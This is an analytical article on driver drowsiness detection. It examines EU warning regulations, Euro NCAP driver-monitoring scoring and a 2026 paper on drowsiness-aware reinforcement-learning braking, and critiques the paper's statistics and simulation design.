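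Brain imaging suggests that it is hard to do better because a sleepy brain can look close to normal a few seconds before attention lapses. Goel and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24 young adults did an attention task in a scanner, once rested and once after a night without sleep. During their slowest responses, the areas that handle vision and attention were less active after the sleepless night than when rested. During their fastest responses, activity in the frontal and parietal areas that control attention was about the same in both sessions, although visual areas were still less active after the sleepless night.

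An eyelid camera detects a lapse that has already begun, so it doesn't need to predict one. Euro NCAP counts an eye closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. The median microsleep in Skorucak and colleagues' study lasted 3.4 seconds, so a car that waited three seconds would have only 0.4 seconds left to act differently during a microsleep of that length, and it would miss microsleeps shorter than three seconds.

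Timing eye closures works better for the long lapses that cause most of the harm. If a driver's eyes stay closed for ten seconds and the car classifies the driver as asleep after three, a hazard that begins at a random moment in those ten seconds has a 70% chance of appearing after that point. A one-second threshold would raise the chance to 90%, but alert drivers also sometimes close their eyes for a second, for example when they sneeze.

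### Drivers misjudge their own drowsiness

Cars would have less need to estimate drowsiness if drivers could judge their own. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives* (2023) reports on 90 people aged 21 to 55 who drove 150 miles on a simulated motorway in Iowa. They began at 11 p.m. or 2:30 a.m., after a day without naps or caffeine. During the drive they rated their drowsiness on a nine-point scale, and the researchers used video to measure how much of each minute the drivers' eyelids were closed.

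Drivers' ratings of their own drowsiness were only moderately correlated with the eyelid measurements. When drivers rated their drowsiness as low, the eyelid measure put 75% of them at moderate or high drowsiness. When a driver's eyes were closed for more than 15 seconds of a one-minute interval, the driver rated their drowsiness as low 25% of the time. The 25% figure is a better guide to how often a dangerously sleepy driver fails to recognise it, because the 75% figure depends on how many people in the experiment were drowsy, and the researchers had designed it to make nearly everyone drowsy.

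Drivers who recognised that they were drowsy mostly kept going. They passed a rest area about every 20 miles, where they could nap, walk around or drink coffee, but about half never stopped. Even when drivers rated themselves extremely drowsy and could take a break, they drove on more than 75% of the time. Only their own sense of drowsiness reliably predicted whether they would stop. Eyelid closure and worsening control of the car were only weakly related to stopping.

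The payment scheme may have kept some people driving. The researchers promised a dollar for every minute saved, up to $50, and said anyone who crashed or ran off the road would lose everything, but they paid everyone in full. The scheme imitates the wish to get home, but drivers in a simulator do not risk their lives. Eyelid closure is also an imperfect measure of sleepiness, so some of the disagreement may come from the video rather than the drivers.

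### The EU warning rule and its test

The EU nevertheless uses drivers' own ratings as the standard for drowsiness warnings. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* has applied since July 2022 to cars, vans, buses and lorries that can exceed 70 km/h. The warning system must alert a driver who reaches 8 on the Karolinska scale, where staying awake takes some effort, and may do so at 7. It must use information from the vehicle, such as steering or lane position, and may add other signals. Drivers can mute the warnings until they next start the vehicle but cannot switch off the monitoring.

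A machine cannot imitate a drowsy driver well enough to test such a system, so the carmaker has to run a trial with at least ten people. They rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. A warning counts as correct if the rating before or after it is 7 or higher. If a rating reaches 8 without a warning, the system has missed a drowsy driver, unless the next rating drops back below 8. For each participant, the carmaker then calculates

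sensitivity = correct warnings / (correct warnings + misses)

The system passes if its average sensitivity across participants is above 40%, or above 35% in a trial on open roads. It can also pass if a statistical lower bound on its sensitivity exceeds 20%. The Commission prefers this second criterion because it accounts for differences between drivers. Under the first, a system that caught every drowsy spell in five people and none in five others would average 50% and pass.

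Neither criterion limits false alarms, so a system that sounded every five minutes would have perfect sensitivity. The approval authority could still object, because the rule requires carmakers to minimise errors and to document how the behaviour that triggers the warning relates to drowsiness. The European Commission says the pass mark is modest because the technology is immature and the effects of drowsiness vary.

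Self-ratings weaken the test in another way. If the system fails to warn a driver whose eyes keep closing but who reports a 6, the test does not count a miss, because the rating never reached the threshold. The test is therefore least informative about the drivers who most need an outside warning. Carmakers may instead use eyelid closure, brain recordings or expert ratings of video if they can show that the measure is equivalent to the Karolinska threshold.

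Ratings taken five minutes apart cannot show whether a warning came seconds or minutes before a lapse. The system may also take almost five minutes to start monitoring after the vehicle reaches the required speed, and the typical participant in Skorucak and colleagues' study had a microsleep well before that. Few drivers would nod off so quickly on a real road, but someone who sets off exhausted might.

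A separate EU rule covers distraction. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require a warning when the driver looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for more than 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. This includes looking at a phone in the lap or a screen in the centre of the dashboard. According to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU legislation, the rule took effect in July 2024 and has covered all new vehicles in the relevant categories since 7 July 2026.

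The distraction warning depends on where the driver is looking, so a drowsy driver who stares at the road does not trigger it. Wider use of the warning may help drowsy drivers indirectly, because a camera that tracks gaze can usually also see the eyelids. The rule allows carmakers to add warnings based on other signs but does not require them to check whether the driver is sleepy.

Other countries may follow the EU's approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) lists a UN distraction regulation, based on the EU rule, as adopted in March 2026. At the same session, regulators discussed a draft drowsiness regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* also describes as based on the EU's version.

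### What Euro NCAP's 0.2 seconds can do

Euro NCAP goes further than the law because it scores how the car responds as well as how it warns the driver. A car can earn two points each for drowsiness, microsleep and sleep, with half a point for a warning and one and a half for changing how its safety systems behave. It can earn another two points if it can bring itself to a safe stop when the driver is unresponsive.

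| Driver's state | Sign the car has to detect | Response that earns the larger share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | Equivalent to a Karolinska rating above 7 | Earlier collision warning or braking, with stronger lane support |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1–2 seconds | As for drowsiness, or steering and speed assistance |
| Asleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | As for drowsiness, or steering and speed assistance |
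| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds, or gaze not back on the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | The car slows to a stop or below 10 km/h, keeping its distance from traffic ahead |

For the first three states, collision warning, automatic braking or both must start at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver. The protocol describes this as an allowance for longer reaction times. The requirement covers approaches to a stationary or slower car and to a stationary motorcycle. Drivers cannot cancel the earlier setting by hand. It lasts until the journey ends or the monitoring shows that the driver has recovered.

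The effect of starting automatic braking 0.2 seconds earlier depends on speed. The table compares braking that starts 0.6 seconds before impact, which roughly matches the UN limits for cars, with braking that starts 0.2 seconds earlier. It uses the earlier formula linking impact speed to the start of braking, and assumes a stationary obstacle and braking at 9 metres per second squared.

| Approach speed (km/h) | Impact speed, braking from 0.6 s (km/h) | Impact speed, braking from 0.8 s (km/h) |
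|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | Stops in time |
| 60 | 36 | 22 |
| 80 | 57 | 47 |
| 108 | 86 | 78 |

The extra time prevents the crash at 50 km/h but removes only about 19% of the impact energy at 108 km/h. Cars that brake earlier than the UN limits require would do better to begin with, but the absolute gain on a motorway would still be modest.

A carmaker can also meet the requirement by issuing the collision warning 0.2 seconds earlier without braking any earlier. This is a weaker measure because a sleepless night delayed braking by more than twice that on average in Lowrie and Brownlow's simulator study, and an earlier warning does almost nothing for a driver who sleeps through it. Two cars could therefore earn the same points although only one brakes earlier for a sleeping driver.

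Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) describes how the organisation checks these claims. For drowsiness, it relies mainly on a file from the carmaker but may investigate. For microsleep and sleep, a test driver on a track closes both eyes, and the laboratory checks whether the car reacts earlier than it does for an attentive driver. The laboratory does this only once for the two states together. Because the test driver is awake, the check confirms that the camera and timer work but cannot show how the system responds to the half-closed lids and open-eyed lapses of a sleepy person.

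Evaluators also drive each car on public roads and note unnecessary warnings. Euro NCAP may withhold points for a feature that drivers would find seriously annoying. The EU pass criteria have no such check on false alarms. Carmakers have a strong incentive to take part, because Euro NCAP has said that cars need to link the driver's state to the sensitivity of their assistance systems to earn the highest ratings.

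### A detector that reads two minutes of heartbeats

In *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues described a system that would connect drowsiness detection to the brakes more closely. They trained one piece of software to recognise drowsiness from heart signals and another to control a simulated car.

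The heart recordings came from a public database of ten volunteers aged 20 to 50. After a short night's sleep, each drove a simulator in a dark, quiet room for two hours on two days, pressing a button whenever they felt drowsy. The researchers took two-minute windows of the recordings linked to the button presses and an equal number from periods without drowsiness. They cut each window into six overlapping 50-second pieces and fed the measurements from each piece, in order, to a neural network.

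In the final test the network caught 69 of 79 drowsy windows (87%) and raised 2 false alarms in 79 alert ones. These are good results for a heart signal, but the test makes them look better than they would on the road. The researchers tried about 60 ways of cutting up the windows, and accuracy for the same type of network ranged from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to 91%. Picking the best of so many options tends to overstate accuracy. They also do not say whether recordings from the same volunteer appeared in both the training and the test data. If they did, the network may have learned features specific to the ten volunteers' hearts.

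Half the windows in the test were drowsy, whereas few are in ordinary traffic. Macek's estimate for the US is that drivers are drowsy in about 1.57% of driving. At that rate, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, the share of flagged windows in which the driver really is drowsy would be

(0.0157 × 0.873) / (0.0157 × 0.873 + 0.9843 × 0.025) ≈ 36%

So almost two out of three alarms would be false. Two false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true share of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about one in seven to four in five. Macek's figure also comes from eyelid closure, while the network learned from button presses, so "drowsy" may not mean quite the same thing in both.

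The button presses have the weakness the AAA Foundation's experiment exposed. They mark the moments when people noticed they were drowsy, so a network trained on them may not recognise a driver who has not noticed. The two-minute window is also long. A car at 108 km/h covers 3.6 kilometres in that time, and a 3.4-second microsleep takes up less than 3% of it.

### An agent that brakes half a second late

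The second piece of software learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the agent) tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to rewards and penalties. For each situation s and action a, the agent estimates a value Q(s, a), which stands for the total reward it can expect. After every step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Hafidi and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 90% of an immediate one. They used two networks, one to choose the next action and one to value it, because a single network tends to overestimate.

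The agent drove a car behind one other vehicle in the CARLA simulator. At each step it received its speed, its last action, the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and whether the heart-signal network had detected drowsiness. It could brake at four strengths, coast or accelerate fully. It earned rewards for staying at least two seconds behind the other vehicle, but no more than ten metres beyond that, and received the largest penalty for a collision. Whenever the drowsiness signal was on, the simulation delayed the agent's actions by half a second.

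One of 1,000 random scenarios of up to 30 seconds ended early, presumably in a crash, since only a collision ends a scenario early. That is a success rate of 99.9%, although the paper's abstract gives 99.99%. Even in these simple scenarios, one failure in 1,000 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 180.

The agent kept almost the same average distance with and without the drowsiness delay (22.89 and 22.90 metres) and braked slightly harder with it. These distances suggest low speeds, because a car that stays at least two seconds behind the one ahead and averages 23 metres of distance cannot average more than about 41 km/h. Drowsy-driving crashes happen mostly on faster roads.

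The two-second gap may explain much of the success, because a half-second delay uses up only a quarter of it when both cars brake equally hard. An agent that ignored drowsiness but kept the same gap might have done nearly as well. Hafidi and colleagues compared their agent with three other kinds of learning agent, but not with one that lacked the drowsiness signal, so their results cannot show that detecting drowsiness made the car safer.

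### Where the half second came from

Hafidi and colleagues write that drowsy reaction times range from 500 milliseconds to 20 minutes, citing the 2009 review by Goel and colleagues. They use the minimum as the delay, to test whether the agent can adapt to a minimal impairment. The range is not in the review, whose text, table and figure captions give no reaction time of 20 minutes. Its passage on lapses describes failures to respond that last from half a second to many seconds. Someone who does not respond for 20 minutes is asleep, so 20 minutes is not a reaction time.

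The lower end of the range, half a second, is a real figure, but it is the conventional threshold for a lapse on the button-press test, counted from the signal to the response. A rested person takes about a quarter of a second to respond, so a response that only just counts as a lapse is about a quarter of a second later than normal. Adding the full half second to the time an action normally takes therefore mistakes a total response time for extra delay.

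Half a second is a realistic average for the extra braking delay, close to the 464 milliseconds that Lowrie and Brownlow measured after a night awake. But the average is a poor guide to how drowsiness affects braking. A drowsy driver may brake almost normally and then fail to respond for several seconds, whereas the simulated delay is identical every time. The agent practised only with the half-second delay, in which a car travelling at 11 metres per second covers about 6 metres, comfortably within the agent's average following distance. During a 3.4-second microsleep, the car would travel about 37 metres, well beyond that distance.

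The most serious difficulty is that the simulation applies the delay to the car's own brakes. Hafidi and colleagues describe the delay as the error of a drowsy driver, but in their simulation the agent works the pedals and there is no driver. A computer can brake without waiting for the driver, and its own delay comes from its sensors, software and brake hardware, which drowsiness doesn't slow. Automatic braking could therefore avoid the drowsy driver's delay that the simulation includes.

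The agent's commands could stand for advice that a human has to carry out, in which case a delay makes sense. But the system would then be a warning system, and its success would depend on the long gaps that the simulation leaves out. The delay could also be a general test of whether the agent can tolerate slow hardware, which would be useful but has nothing to do with drowsiness.

### What adaptive braking could still offer

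Because a drowsiness estimate takes minutes to form, it suits decisions that can also wait minutes. A car that classified its driver as drowsy could lower its speed or lengthen the gap it keeps in cruise control. Slowing from 108 to 90 km/h cuts the braking distance at 7 metres per second squared from 64 to 45 metres, whether the driver or the car brakes. Hafidi and colleagues criticise a 2024 system by Yousaf and colleagues, which used brain recordings to adjust speed by fixed rules, because the software did not learn the adjustments from traffic. However, fixed rules are easier for a regulator to check.

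Adaptive timing could also limit the unneeded warnings that come with an earlier setting. In the earlier example, raising the assumed reaction time from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds increased the share of warnings that drivers did not need from 8% to 49%. With the heart-signal network's detection rates and Macek's estimate of how common drowsiness is, a car would use the earlier setting for only about 4% of driving time. Alert drivers would keep the later setting for nearly all of their driving, while most drowsy drivers would get the earlier one. This would hold only if the network performed as well on strangers in traffic as it did on ten volunteers in a dark room.

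In the 2026 design by Hafidi and colleagues, the software learns how to respond to drowsiness, so it may work well in situations it was trained on and be hard to predict in others. Euro NCAP's 2026 scheme sets a minimum change of 0.2 seconds, which a laboratory can verify in a few runs, and leaves the detection method to the carmaker. Only Euro NCAP's scheme also has a response for a driver whose eyes have already closed. The take-over time budgets that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2026 also adapt to the driver, but they assume the driver will eventually respond.

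A more informative simulation would include a simulated driver who sometimes responded normally, sometimes late and sometimes not at all, with lapse lengths drawn from recordings of sleepy people. The automatic brakes would act without any added delay. Researchers could run the same hazards with three versions of the car, one with perfect information about the driver's state, one that relied on an imperfect detector and one that made no adjustment for drowsiness. Comparing both crashes and unnecessary braking across the three would show whether the detector was worth having.

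Some drowsy drivers would still go undetected. The heart-signal network missed 10 of its 79 drowsy windows, and an EU-approved warning system may miss more than half of drowsy spells. The setting a car uses for drivers it classifies as alert must therefore also protect some who are falling asleep.
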